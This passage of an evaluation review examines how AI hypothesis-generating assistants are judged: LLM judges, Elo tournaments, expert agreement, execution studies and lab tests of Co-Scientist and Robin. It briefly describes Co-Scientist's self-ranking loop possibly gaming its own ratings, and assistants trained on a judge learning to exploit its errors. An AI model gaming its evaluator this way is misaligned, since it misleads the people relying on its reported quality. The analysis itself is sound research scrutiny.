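The assistant's contribution is the difference between the gains, 1.1 − 0.6 = 0.5 points. Without the "usual tools" condition, the whole 1.1 points would have seemed to come from the assistant.

The time limit has to include the minutes people spend reading and rejecting the assistant's suggestions. Otherwise, an assistant that produces 30 mediocre hypotheses would seem to take no time to use.

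In this crossover design, every researcher works both with the assistant and with the usual tools, and the team counterbalances the order and the questions. Carry-over is still a risk. Researchers who use the assistant first may learn from it to question each assumption and keep doing so without it, which would raise their later scores with the usual tools and make the assistant look less useful.

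To see how the assistant helped, evaluators can use logs to trace when each final hypothesis's variables, mechanism, conditions and prediction first appeared, and whether the researcher or the assistant introduced them. The assistant may have supplied the mechanism and the researcher the test, or the researcher may have rejected every suggestion but sharpened the prediction while explaining why. Evaluators can also find the researcher's own ideas that disappeared after the assistant made suggestions, which they couldn't detect by rating only the final text.

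But a log can't show what would have happened without the assistant. The researcher might have thought of the same mechanism later anyway, or might have typed a new idea only because of something the assistant wrote. So the study needs the comparison condition as well as the logs.

To test for anchoring, the team could also compare researchers who write their own hypothesis before seeing the assistant's with researchers who write theirs after. If the second group's hypotheses are closer to the assistant's, and to each other, the assistant has anchored that group, even if each hypothesis scores well individually.

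### What rating ideas one at a time misses

A laboratory usually wants several hypotheses to choose from, and even good hypotheses can make a poor set if they are all alike. Suppose a laboratory tests five hypotheses, each with a 20% chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is true is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If they are one hypothesis in five wordings, the chance is 20%. Experts who rated the hypotheses one at a time could give both sets the same scores.

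In the Si study, only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the AI system generated on each topic were distinct, even though its prompt included the titles of its earlier ideas and an instruction to avoid them. The proportion of new ideas fell with each batch until almost all were repeats. Software counted an idea as a repeat if its similarity to an earlier one was above 0.8, so the total depends on that cut-off. There is no comparable figure for humans, because nobody has asked one researcher for 4,000 ideas. The reviewers didn't see the repeats because the system removed them beforehand.

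Different language models also tend to propose the same ideas. In the ophthalmology study, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 read the same paper about an AI system for diabetic eye disease, and both proposed studying its cost-effectiveness and its use in different types of diabetes. Bao and colleagues measured this similarity across the 26 models in their survey. Models that don't reason before answering gave especially similar hypotheses about the same paper. Reasoning models differed more from each other and covered a wider range, though we can't tell from the data whether their range is as wide as that of human scientists. The survey's ratings don't reflect how similar the models' hypotheses were, because each scientist received the five hypotheses that differed most.

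Bao and colleagues also looked for null hypotheses, which predict no effect, relationship or difference. In their example about small loans, a null hypothesis would be that pressure from other group members makes no difference to repayment. Such a hypothesis can be valuable when most of a field believes the opposite. Scientists rarely proposed null hypotheses, and each of the 26 models, including two systems that could search the web, proposed them even less often.

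Their explanation is that journals publish few null results, so language models' training data contains few of them. The task may also have contributed, because the models had to respond to a puzzle, and "this factor has no effect" seldom solves one. Researchers could easily ask an assistant directly for the null hypothesis most worth testing and have experts judge the answers.

Ideas can also be of the same kind but about different subjects. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, took 11,683 papers from machine learning conferences and *Nature Communications*. For each paper, they gave language models the titles and abstracts of four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it, and asked for a new idea. They then sorted the human and AI ideas by motivation and by method, using seven categories for each.

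The largest difference was in how often an idea connected existing work. A "bridging" motivation is that two areas of research should be connected, and a "synthesis" method combines existing approaches:

| Source | Bridging motivation | Synthesis method |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers | 12.1% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.2% | 22.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with reasoning | 59.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.7% | 38.7% |
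| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 71.1% | 52.2% |

Bridging motivations made up 47% to 64% of ideas across the nine models in the main comparison, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the researchers reduced the ideas of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-8B to one-sentence summaries, "integrate" was the main verb in 34% of the summaries, compared with 2% for the published papers. The papers more often replaced one part of an existing method or separated two things that earlier work had treated as one.

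Some of this difference probably comes from the task. A model that is given half a dozen papers and told to find gaps across them will naturally look for ways to connect them. Chen, Zhao and Cohan found much the same preference with other prompts, but the models still started from only a few papers. The human authors could draw on years of experience, failed experiments and conversations with colleagues. They had also worked on their ideas for months, and the ideas had passed peer review, while the models had one attempt.

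Reasoning made both models in the table rely more on bridging and synthesis, whereas Bao and colleagues found that reasoning models' hypotheses were more varied. These results can both be right, because Bao and colleagues measured how similar the hypotheses were in content, while Chen, Zhao and Cohan classified them by the kind of idea they proposed. Ten proposals that each combine a different pair of methods would vary in content but all be the same kind of idea.

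### Comparisons with newer models

Several studies from autumn 2026 use newer models and compare AI output with published papers or complete projects, a tougher standard than ideas that researchers wrote within ten days.

*IdeaTaste* compares more than 90,000 AI proposals in four areas of computer science with papers that human researchers published in 2026. The six models that wrote the proposals could search only literature from before 2026. Even human papers in the same area rarely share an idea, so the benchmark uses the overlap among the 2026 papers as a baseline. The AI proposals overlapped with the human papers about 18% as much as the human papers overlapped with each other. The proposals matched the human papers' problems and motivations much more often than their specific methods and research plans.

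A proposal that matches no human paper could still be a good idea that everyone has overlooked, so the researchers asked experts to review some of the proposals alongside human papers, without telling them the source of each. The AI proposals were furthest behind on expected success and closest on presentation, and those that matched no human paper were rated lowest. This is evidence, though not conclusive, against the unmatched proposals being overlooked good ideas. Published ideas have an advantage on expected success because researchers tend to abandon projects that fail. Bao and colleagues found that scientists prefer ideas resembling their own. Several of the models were also small and cheap, such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

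*IdeaTaste* also shows that instructions can make a set of proposals more varied. In machine learning systems, the 2026 papers scored 85 out of 100 for the variety of their ideas. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 17 when it was free to choose its subject and 15 when it had a map of the field's popular topics. It scored 53 when each copy of the model had an assigned topic and could look up what the others had proposed. Its overlap with the human papers rose only from 1.4% to 2.3%, compared with 13.6% among the human papers themselves. A scientist who wants a range of hypotheses would probably do better to divide the question into parts before asking than to ask the same question repeatedly.

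The most widely reported comparison is a study of 936 AI agents that 35 laboratories ran for 12 weeks. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) summarises the result as more rigorous research with far fewer new concepts. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that people chose the topics and supplied the computers, and the agents ran the experiments and wrote the papers. In a blind comparison of 202 of these papers with 202 human preprints, the agents' papers scored 2.0 points higher on a ten-point scale for rigour and 0.4 points lower for novelty.

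The difference in novelty is weak evidence, because the raters were two Gemini models that could read the papers but not run the code. In the same study, all 21 text-only AI judges tested failed a basic check using scrambled text. The agents' overall lead came entirely from one laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results.

The headline result about new concepts comes from a second comparison, of papers on how AI models can keep learning without forgetting. Of 166 human papers, 90% introduced a new concept, such as a method, benchmark or phenomenon, compared with 20% of 125 agent papers. But all the human papers had been accepted at major conferences, which select for novelty, while the agent papers had not gone through any such selection. A fairer comparison would include human papers that those conferences rejected. The gap is so large that some of it would probably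 remain. The comparison also covers finished papers rather than hypotheses, so it could miss an agent's novel hypothesis if the agent wrote up only a careful negative result.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, an agent receives the central question of a good but unpublished paper, and that paper's authors grade what it produces. This design could work well for evaluating hypotheses. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) appears to describe the same two cases. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and the same starting point as two human teams. It completed a lot of engineering, but neither of its papers made real progress on the problem, and experts rejected both.

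Two cases are too few to give a success rate, and authors who grade a rival answer to their own question are neither blind nor neutral. Both problems would be easier to fix in a study of hypotheses alone, which would take hours instead of days. Dozens of laboratories could set aside unpublished questions, as in the test proposed earlier for Co-Scientist. Outside experts would then rate the assistant's hypothesis and the laboratory's original one without knowing which was which, instead of checking whether the two matched.

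## Can a language model replace the expert raters?

Blind comparisons take outside experts a lot of time. Sternlicht and colleagues had a computer science professor compare 30 pairs of research ideas for novelty, which took about five hours, or ten minutes a pair. At that speed, comparing every pair among 24 hypotheses would take one expert 46 hours. Many developers therefore use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score or compare hypotheses in place of a human rater.

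### Scores, pairs and tournaments

In direct scoring, the judge reads one hypothesis and a rubric and returns a number. Scoring 24 hypotheses takes only 24 calls, but many will tie if the judge gives nearly all of them similar scores.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two hypotheses and must pick one, but its choice can depend on which comes first. Sternlicht and colleagues therefore asked about each pair six times, three times in each order, and counted an even split as a tie. Even Claude Opus 4.6, one of their strongest judges, tied on as many as 35% of pairs in some set-ups.

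A tournament converts pairwise results into a rating for each hypothesis, without needing every possible pair. The usual basis is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each hypothesis a strength *s* and assumes that A beats B with probability $s_A/(s_A+s_B)$. Elo ratings, which come from chess, put these strengths on a logarithmic scale and update them after each match:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}, \qquad R_A^{\text{new}} = R_A + K(S - P)$$

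Here *P* is the predicted chance that A wins, *S* is 1 if A wins and 0 if it loses, and *K* limits how far one match can move a rating. Suppose the hypothesis that a fungicide kills the honeybee colonies has a rating of 1,400, and the hypothesis about warm Octobers has 1,200. The formula gives the fungicide hypothesis a 76% chance of winning. If *K* is 32 and the fungicide hypothesis wins, it gains about 8 points and the other loses about 8. If it loses, its rating falls by about 24 points to 1,376, and the other rises to 1,224.

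The ratings depend only on which hypothesis the judge picked in each match, so they would be the same whether or not the fungicide harms bees.

### What Co-Scientist's rising rating measures

Gottweis and colleagues used Elo ratings to track Co-Scientist's progress on 203 research goals. They divided the hypotheses for each goal into ten equal groups, from earliest to latest, and averaged the ratings of the best ones in each group. The ratings rose over the run, and on a subset of 15 difficult goals they were still rising at the end. Gottweis and colleagues interpret the rise as an improvement in quality.

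But the ratings come from Co-Scientist's own Ranking agent, which ran on Gemini 2.0, like the agents that wrote the hypotheses. Suppose the Ranking agent overrates hypotheses that contain long lists of molecular pathways. The Meta-review agent passes the tournament's recurring criticisms to the other agents, so later hypotheses would mention more pathways, win more matches and get higher ratings. The graph would look the same as if the hypotheses had improved. Gottweis and colleagues point out that the system does not directly optimize Elo ratings, but this feedback makes it do so indirectly.

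Elo ratings also depend on the other hypotheses being compared. Adding a batch of poor hypotheses would give the existing ones easy wins and raise their ratings, even though they had not improved.

The biomedical experts who wrote the 15 difficult goals also entered their own "best guess" hypotheses in the tournament. Co-Scientist's hypotheses eventually got higher ratings than the experts', and a figure caption describes them as higher quality. The ratings came from the Gemini judge, whose criticisms Co-Scientist had used throughout the run to revise its hypotheses.

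Four separate LLM judges, two from OpenAI and two from Google, also preferred Co-Scientist's answers, which makes it less likely that one model was favouring its own output. All four could still share a preference that experts don't have. Gottweis and colleagues say that the experts' rankings on 11 goals appear to agree with the Elo ratings. However, as calculated earlier, those rankings are consistent with no difference between the systems, so they do little to validate the ratings.

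### How closely do judges match experts?

In the largest test of LLM judges, Bao and colleagues compared three models' scores with the scientists' ratings from their survey. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which can search the web. They used the same rubric and nine-point scale as the scientists. No model's scores correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' scores for novelty, feasibility or probability. The models agreed most with the scientists on probability.

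The judges' scores bunched in the upper middle of the scale. Prompting the judges to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation by only 0.33 points. Giving them the scientist's own hypotheses, to help them imitate the scientist's outlook, usually improved the match with the scientist's scores slightly, but worsened it for Deep Research's novelty scores.

A second scientist might not have achieved a correlation much higher than 0.35, since the conference data discussed earlier imply a correlation of about 0.34 between two reviewers. But averaging the scores of several people removes some of their mistakes, while asking the same model ten times mostly repeats its own.

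Bao and colleagues also tested the judges on 5,000 pairs of hypotheses in which the same scientist had scored one higher than the other. The table shows how often each judge picked the hypothesis that the scientist had scored higher. It also includes two models that Bao and colleagues trained on the survey's ratings, each tested on pairs from its own field.

| Judge | Method | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
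|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini Deep Research | Separate scores | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research | Direct comparison | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Separate scores | 41% | 40% | 48% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Direct comparison | 55% | 56% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Separate scores | 30% | 36% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Direct comparison | 53% | 58% | 60% |
| Trained model, biology | Separate scores | 69% | 62% | 67% |
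| Trained model, social science | Separate scores | 64% | 62% | 67% |

The test counted it as a mistake when a judge gave both hypotheses the same score, so Gemini's 30% for novelty doesn't mean it usually preferred the wrong one. A judge that tied on half the pairs and was right about 60% of the others would also get 30%.

Direct comparison removes the ties, but the answers changed when Bao and colleagues swapped the order of the hypotheses or asked which was worse instead of which was better. They conclude that existing judges fall short of the 61% agreement between conference reviewers. But in their table, Deep Research reaches 61% for novelty and probability by direct comparison, although that figure might change if the question were worded differently.

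Simpler novelty metrics performed at or barely above chance. Some count word combinations that are missing from the research puzzle, and others measure how far a hypothesis is from the puzzle in meaning. Their poor performance isn't surprising, since a hypothesis can express a familiar idea in unusual words.

There is much less evidence from medicine. Vasu and colleagues compared experts' ratings of 15 outputs from their HypER model with those of a judge based on GPT-4. The correlations were 0.53 for clarity, 0.57 for impact, 0.38 for feasibility and 0.27 for originality. With only 15 outputs, the true correlation for clarity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.82, so we can't tell from these figures which qualities the judge rates well. The judge's originality scores had a standard deviation of only 0.27 on a five-point scale, so it too gave nearly every output the same score. Vasu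 and colleagues suggest that such judges reward fluency over scientific plausibility, which may be true but needs testing on more outputs.

### Do newer judges do better?

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (June 2026) tests two newer judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Its benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 research questions that language models reconstructed from 746 computer science papers. An AI system reads the earlier work that influenced a paper and proposes five research questions. The judges compare these with the paper's question.

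In each of two rounds, two experts and both judges assessed 50 pairs of questions, choosing the less obvious question in each pair or calling a tie. GPT-5.5 wrote the AI questions for the first round. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them for the second, using a prompt with fewer restrictions that was intended to produce broader questions.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| The two experts agreed | 60% | 54% |
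| An expert and a judge agreed | 22–40% | 30–40% |
| The two judges agreed | 52% | 62% |
| Experts chose the published paper's question | 56–78% | 56–62% |
| Judges chose the published paper's question | 8–18% | 22–38% |

The two experts also agreed only weakly with each other, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.2 in both rounds. Kappa between an expert and a judge was never above 0.06, so a judge's verdict was almost no help in predicting an expert's verdict on the same pair.

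The experts found many of the AI questions narrow, and the judges could detect this when asked directly. In the first round, they identified the published question as less tied to its sources in 82% and 90% of pairs. Yet narrowness didn't lower the novelty scores the judges gave, and may have raised them. When the new prompt made Gemini's questions broader, Gemini's own average originality score for them fell from 2.39 to 1.90 out of 3.

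A judge's verdict on narrowness still cannot replace an expert's verdict on novelty. The two matched in up to 76% of pairs, but the expert and judge with that highest figure would have matched in about 71% by chance, because both chose the published question most of the time. The paper nevertheless treats the 76% as strong agreement. For the other expert, agreement was slightly below chance.

The gap between experts and judges may be somewhat exaggerated. The published questions came from frequently cited papers, which the experts might have recognised even though the comparison was blind. Each AI question was also the best of five, apparently according to the judges' own scores, and selecting on those scores favours questions that the judges overrate.

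Sternlicht and colleagues tested six language models as judges in October 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Some did well at judging whether single ideas were novel. Opus 4.6 had an F1 score of 80.5 out of 100 on human ideas, and 88.9 when AI ideas replaced the unoriginal human ones. But the benchmark leaves out human ideas whose originality is in doubt, and most hypotheses a laboratory has to choose between are harder to tell apart than the ideas in the benchmark.

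The judges were also very sensitive to the wording of the prompt. One prompt told the judge that conference reviewers had found one of two ideas novel and the other not, and asked which was which. Another asked which idea was novel without mentioning reviewers. On pairs of one human and one AI idea, switching from the first prompt to the second lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points and changed its verdict on 55.8% of pairs. When two verdicts on the same pair differ, at most one can be right, so these changes are evidence of unreliability even if some of the benchmark's labels are wrong.

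On pairs of human ideas, the same change shifted GPT-5.4's accuracy by about 7 points, compared with 21 for Opus 4.6. A developer who had tested both judges on human ideas would have chosen GPT-5.4 as the steadier one, but it was far less steady on AI ideas.

The wording of the prompt can also affect which of two AI systems appears better. When Sternlicht and colleagues compared ideas from a stronger and a weaker model, changing the prompt altered a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average and moved the stronger model's share of wins by up to 29 percentage points. A developer who tries several prompts and reports the most favourable one could easily make a system look better than an equally good competitor.

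More computation did not reliably improve the judges. Reducing their reasoning effort usually made little difference, and helped some. A judge built on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, with unlimited web searches, scored 11 points below Opus 4.6 and cost ten times as much. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may be better judges. Their developers would still need to show that the verdicts stay the same when the prompt changes.

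### A judge trained on scientists' ratings

Despite these results, there is a good case for automating some of the work. Sternlicht and colleagues spent about $15,000 on model fees for their whole study, including discarded runs. A model judge with a fixed prompt can also apply the same instructions to a thousand hypotheses, whereas human raters get tired and drop out.

The strongest evidence in favour of automation comes from the models that Bao and colleagues trained. They started with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open-weight model, and taught it to give each hypothesis a score *r* for each quality. Training used the Bradley-Terry model in the form

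$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

and adjusted the scores so that the scientist's preferred hypothesis got a high probability. The further apart the scientist's ratings were, the larger the gap that training demanded between the scores. The biology model matched biologists' novelty preferences on 69% of pairs. Three leading models trained on people's general preferences got between 47% and 51% for novelty. So scientists' ratings contain a pattern that a model can learn, and prompting alone had not brought it out reliably.

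Training a model to predict expert ratings takes many ratings. Most of the survey's papers were in biology, and only 3% were in chemistry. A model trained on the chemists' ratings alone matched their feasibility preferences on 48% of pairs, while a model trained on ratings from all fields matched them on 59%.

Bao and colleagues conclude that their models exceed human consistency because the 69% is higher than the 61% agreement between conference reviewers, but the two figures come from different tasks. The reviewers scored finished papers, mostly in computer science, whereas the model compared hypotheses for novelty. Differences in strictness between reviewers also lowered the 61%, but not the 69%, because the model only had to predict which of two hypotheses a single scientist had scored higher.

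The model's prompt also included the scientist's own hypotheses from the paper. Scientists tend to rate hypotheses like their own as less novel, so the model could do fairly well by picking whichever hypothesis was less like the scientist's. It would often lack this advantage in practice, because a researcher with a new question may not have an answer yet. A fairer benchmark would have a second biologist judge the same pairs with the same information.

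Even a perfect match with experts would show only that the model had learned their taste and any mistakes the whole field makes. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that a model can learn a field's current taste much more easily than how that taste changes. Researchers have to compare a judge's scores with experimental results to find out whether the judge is right.

A judge may also become less accurate once developers train an assistant to raise its scores, because the assistant would learn to exploit any mistakes the judge makes. The 69% applies to hypotheses from models that were not trained on the judge's scores.

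### Dividing the work between judges and experts

LLM judges are most useful for questions whose answers an expert can check quickly, such as whether a hypothesis names a measurable outcome, or which retrieved papers are closest to it. They can also screen out weak hypotheses, as long as someone checks what they discard. Suppose an assistant proposes 200 hypotheses and the judge rejects 140. Experts then rate the other 60 together with 20 randomly chosen rejects, without knowing which are which. If they think one of those 20 is worth testing, the judge has probably discarded about seven good hypotheses. Because the sample is so small, the true number could be as high as 35, so a laboratory that needs to avoid missing good hypotheses should check more of the rejects.

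*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* recommends using several LLM judges and checking whether they agree. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is weak evidence that the judges are right. In the study's second round, the two LLM judges agreed with each other more often than the two experts did, but they hardly agreed with the experts at all.

A team comparing two systems can use a sample of expert ratings to correct the judge's result. The sample needs to include hypotheses from both systems, since a judge that works on one kind of text may fail on another. The team should also fix the prompt in advance and avoid the judge that either system uses internally. It can then estimate the assistant's lead as

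$$\text{lead} = E_{\text{sample}} + b\,(J_{\text{all}} - J_{\text{sample}})$$

where *E* is the lead according to the experts, *J* is the lead according to the judge, and *b* reflects how much the judge's scores reveal about the experts'. Suppose the judge scores 500 hypotheses from each system and puts the assistant ahead by 0.8 points. Experts rate 40 from each system. On that sample, the judge's lead is 0.7 but the experts' is only 0.3. If *b* were 1, the corrected lead would be 0.4. If the judge's scores vary as much as the experts' and have a correlation of 0.35 with them, *b* should be 0.35, which gives 0.34.

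The benefit depends heavily on that correlation. If the judge has scored far more hypotheses than the experts have, *n* expert ratings combined with the judge's scores are worth about as much as $n/(1-r^2)$ expert ratings alone, where *r* is the correlation. Forty expert ratings would be worth about 46 at a correlation of 0.35, the highest that any prompted judge reached in the survey data, and about 78 at a correlation of 0.7.

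## Do highly rated hypotheses hold up when tested?

A judge that agreed perfectly with the experts would help a laboratory only if the experts could predict which hypotheses will work. Testing whether they can requires execution, meaning carrying out the experiment or project that a hypothesis or research idea proposes.

### Forty-three ideas, a hundred hours each

The most thorough check follows up the 2024 study in which AI ideas scored higher for novelty than human ones. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025; ICLR 2026), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited researchers to turn ideas from that study into finished projects.

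Participants named the topics they wanted to work on and received a random idea on one of them, so they could not pick the most promising ideas. They were not told whether a person or an AI had written it. They had three months to complete the project and were paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus. They could change details of the experiments, such as the datasets, but not the method, and Si and colleagues checked the changes. Forty-three participants finished, 24 with an AI idea and 19 with a human one. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and submitted their code and a short paper. Fifty-eight reviewers then wrote 181 blind reviews of the projects, about four for each.

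The table compares the new scores, from 1 to 10, with the scores that the same ideas had received as proposals:

| Quality | AI ideas, before and after | Change | Human ideas, before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 |
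| Overall | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures (*p* between 0.001 and 0.025). The comparison is fairly precise because each idea serves as its own control.

The "effectiveness" score was a forecast before the ideas were executed and a judgement of actual results afterwards. On the second form, the average AI idea scored between 3, which meant that the method did about as well as existing ones, and 5, which meant mixed results. The average overall scores for both the AI and the human ideas were in the range that the form defined as a rejection from a major conference.

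### What the proposals hid

Reviewers of a proposal often assume that the method will work. One wrote that the value of an AI-generated idea for reducing bias was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out", but still had to give it a score. After the ideas were carried out, almost all the reviewers considered the results. They gave a low overall score to one AI-generated idea, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", because it did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. They also noticed high computing requirements and missing comparisons with earlier methods, which reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked.

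Some AI proposals also included experiments that were too ambitious. One reviewer was excited about "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting" partly because native speakers of several languages would rate the results. The participant who carried it out replaced them with an LLM judge to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the project for lacking human evaluation. Five other AI ideas also lost their human evaluators, but none of the human ideas did. Another AI idea relied on a dataset that doesn't exist. But when Si and colleagues excluded the six ideas that had lost their human evaluators, scores for the AI ideas still fell significantly more than scores for the human ones.

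Separate scales for probability and impact would reduce the first problem, because a reviewer could then call an idea exciting without predicting success.

### How solid is the result?

After execution, the human ideas scored 0.2 to 0.7 points higher than the AI ideas on all four measures, but none of these differences is significant when each idea counts once (*p* between 0.18 and 0.59). The human lead in excitement, effectiveness and overall score is significant if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but reviews of the same project are not independent. The study shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but it is too small to show which group ended up ahead.

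Regression to the mean could explain part of the drop in the AI ideas' effectiveness scores. Ideas selected for high scores usually score lower the next time, because some of the high scores were luck. Participants were assigned ideas at random, which should have prevented this. By chance, however, the AI ideas they completed had unusually high effectiveness forecasts, averaging 6.00 compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the 2024 study. The completed human ideas had slightly low forecasts, averaging 4.83 compared with 5.13. If the drops were measured from the full 2024 averages, the AI ideas would have lost about 1.4 points and the human ideas about 0.35, a difference of about 1.0 instead of 1.8. Luck could therefore account for up to two-fifths of the difference. It doesn't explain the drop in novelty, because the completed ideas had typical novelty scores.

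Dropouts are another concern, since 23 of the 66 people who began didn't finish. One left because the idea was too vague to carry out. The others gave personal reasons, though some of them might have found the time for a better idea. If people were more likely to abandon one kind of idea than the other, the finished projects aren't a random sample of both.

Participants also spent longer on the human ideas, an average of 113 hours compared with 94 for the AI ideas, which may have improved their results. But human ideas probably lose something when strangers carry them out, because their authors may have known things that the proposals left out. Reviewers gave the two groups almost identical scores for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea, so neither group seems to have been carried out much worse than the other.

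The results also cover only ideas about prompting from a 2024 model. Newer models may propose ideas that hold up better, but showing this would require a similar study, since the 2024 ideas also looked good until people tried them.

### Could reviewers tell which ideas would work?

A laboratory choosing among proposals needs to know whether the higher-rated ones do better. Si and colleagues calculated the correlation between each idea's scores before and after execution:

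| Quality | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Excitement | −0.32 | 0.21 |
| Effectiveness | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Overall | −0.09 | 0.16 |

These correlations are close to zero, apart from a negative one for the excitement of AI ideas, which could easily be due to chance with only 24 ideas. The reviewers' average forecast for the effectiveness of human ideas was almost exactly right (4.83, against an actual 4.78), but they had no apparent ability to tell which of those ideas would work.

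That doesn't prove that ratings are useless, because noisy scores can't correlate strongly with anything. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of the average scores before and after execution, the highest correlation to expect is

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

If the reliabilities are about 0.5 and 0.6, which is plausible given the reviewer agreement reported earlier, the correlation can be at most about 0.55. The true correlation for the effectiveness of AI ideas could be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.54. The ratings may therefore have had no predictive value, or they may have predicted results about as well as such noisy scores can. Distinguishing these possibilities would take a few hundred executed ideas.

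### Drugs and targets in the laboratory

Outside computer science, the best-known tests come from two systems that *Nature* described in May 2026, Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin. The table follows their hypotheses from proposal to result:

| Test | Proposed | Tested | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist: leukaemia drugs | 30 shown to oncologists, who chose 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Co-Scientist: leukaemia drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence | A ranked list, from which experts chose 3 | 3 | 1 |
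| Co-Scientist: leukaemia drug combinations | At least 7 | 7 | Mostly positive in one cell line, mixed in another |
| Co-Scientist: targets for liver fibrosis | A ranked list, from which experts chose 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Robin: drugs for an eye disease, first round | At least 10 | 10 | 1 named |
| Robin: drugs for an eye disease, second round | A further set | Several | 1 named |

In the first leukaemia test, binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin reduced the survival of leukaemia cells, while pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate did not. Binimetinib worked at very low doses, but its success was the least surprising. Gottweis and colleagues note that doctors had already tried it on patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment, with limited benefit. Co-Scientist's new suggestion was to give it to patients who had not yet been treated. An experiment on cells in a dish can't test that,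 so the result mostly supported the part of the hypothesis that people already had reason to believe.

For the second test, Co-Scientist had to find drugs that nobody had tried against this leukaemia, without expert feedback. KIRA6 was the one success. The dose needed to halve cell survival was 10 nanomolar in one leukaemia cell line and 180 in a line of non-leukaemia cells, so a dose might exist that harms the cancer and spares other cells. But two of the other three leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, about five and ten times the dose for the non-leukaemia cells. Whether KIRA6 counts as a success therefore depends on which leukaemia line it is judged on. The two drugs that failed had little effect on the line where KIRA6 also did worst.

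Gottweis and colleagues wrongly state in a figure caption in their published paper that laboratory experiments "verified" all the hypotheses Co-Scientist generated. Two of the first five drugs failed, and the team never tested the other 25 that the oncologists saw.

The liver study is more informative because it compares the AI's choices with a scientist's. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked Co-Scientist which proteins that control gene activity might drive liver scarring (fibrosis). They tested drugs against three of its suggestions on small lab-grown pieces of human liver tissue. Drugs against two of the targets reduced scarring without poisoning the cells, while the drug against the third was toxic and didn't help. Gary Peltz, a Stanford scientist and co-author, had picked two other targets after reviewing the literature,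 and neither worked.

Google DeepMind presents this as Co-Scientist beating a scientist with decades of expertise. Two of Co-Scientist's three targets worked and neither of the scientist's two did, but that is very weak evidence that Co-Scientist chose better. If exactly two of the five targets would work whoever chose them, both would be among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time by chance. Experts also chose those three from Co-Scientist's ranking, so human judgement contributed to both sets of targets.

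Robin worked on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Tran explains in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that Robin listed ten possible disease mechanisms and ranked them in a tournament. The winning hypothesis was that patients would benefit if a layer of cells at the back of the eye got better at swallowing debris, a process called phagocytosis. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team tested ten candidate drugs on cells, and one called Y-27632 increased phagocytosis. Robin used the results to propose more drugs, the best of which was ripasudil, an existing treatment for glaucoma. *Put the lab in the loop* also reports two effective drugs.

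Both drugs block the same enzyme, Rho-kinase, so the two successes are not independent. The experiments tested only one step of the hypothesis. They showed that the drugs increase phagocytosis in cells, but did not show that increasing it helps patients. The nine mechanisms that lost the tournament were not tested.

A hypothesis can also succeed in an experiment without being new. Tran reports that earlier research had proposed Rho-kinase inhibitors for macular degeneration. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist who was not involved, said that "anyone in the field would have known about this being a meaningful hypothesis". FutureHouse replied that, to its knowledge, nobody had proposed these drugs for the dry form. In a note on the *Nature* version, Ghareeb (2026) gives more attention to another of Robin's proposals, KL001, an experimental drug that acts on the cells' daily rhythm. The team knows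 of no earlier proposal of that mechanism.

### Why three out of five is not a hit rate

An assistant's hit rate is the share of all its hypotheses that would hold up if tested. The leukaemia result of three successes out of five doesn't give that rate, because oncologists chose the five from 30 candidates. If only three of the 30 would have worked and the oncologists found all of them, the hit rate among the 30 would be 10%, and most of the credit would belong to the oncologists. If 18 would have worked, the hit rate would be 60%, and choosing five at random would probably also have produced about three successes. The 30 were themselves the top of Co-Scientist's ranking, so even their hit rate could differ from the rate for all its hypotheses.

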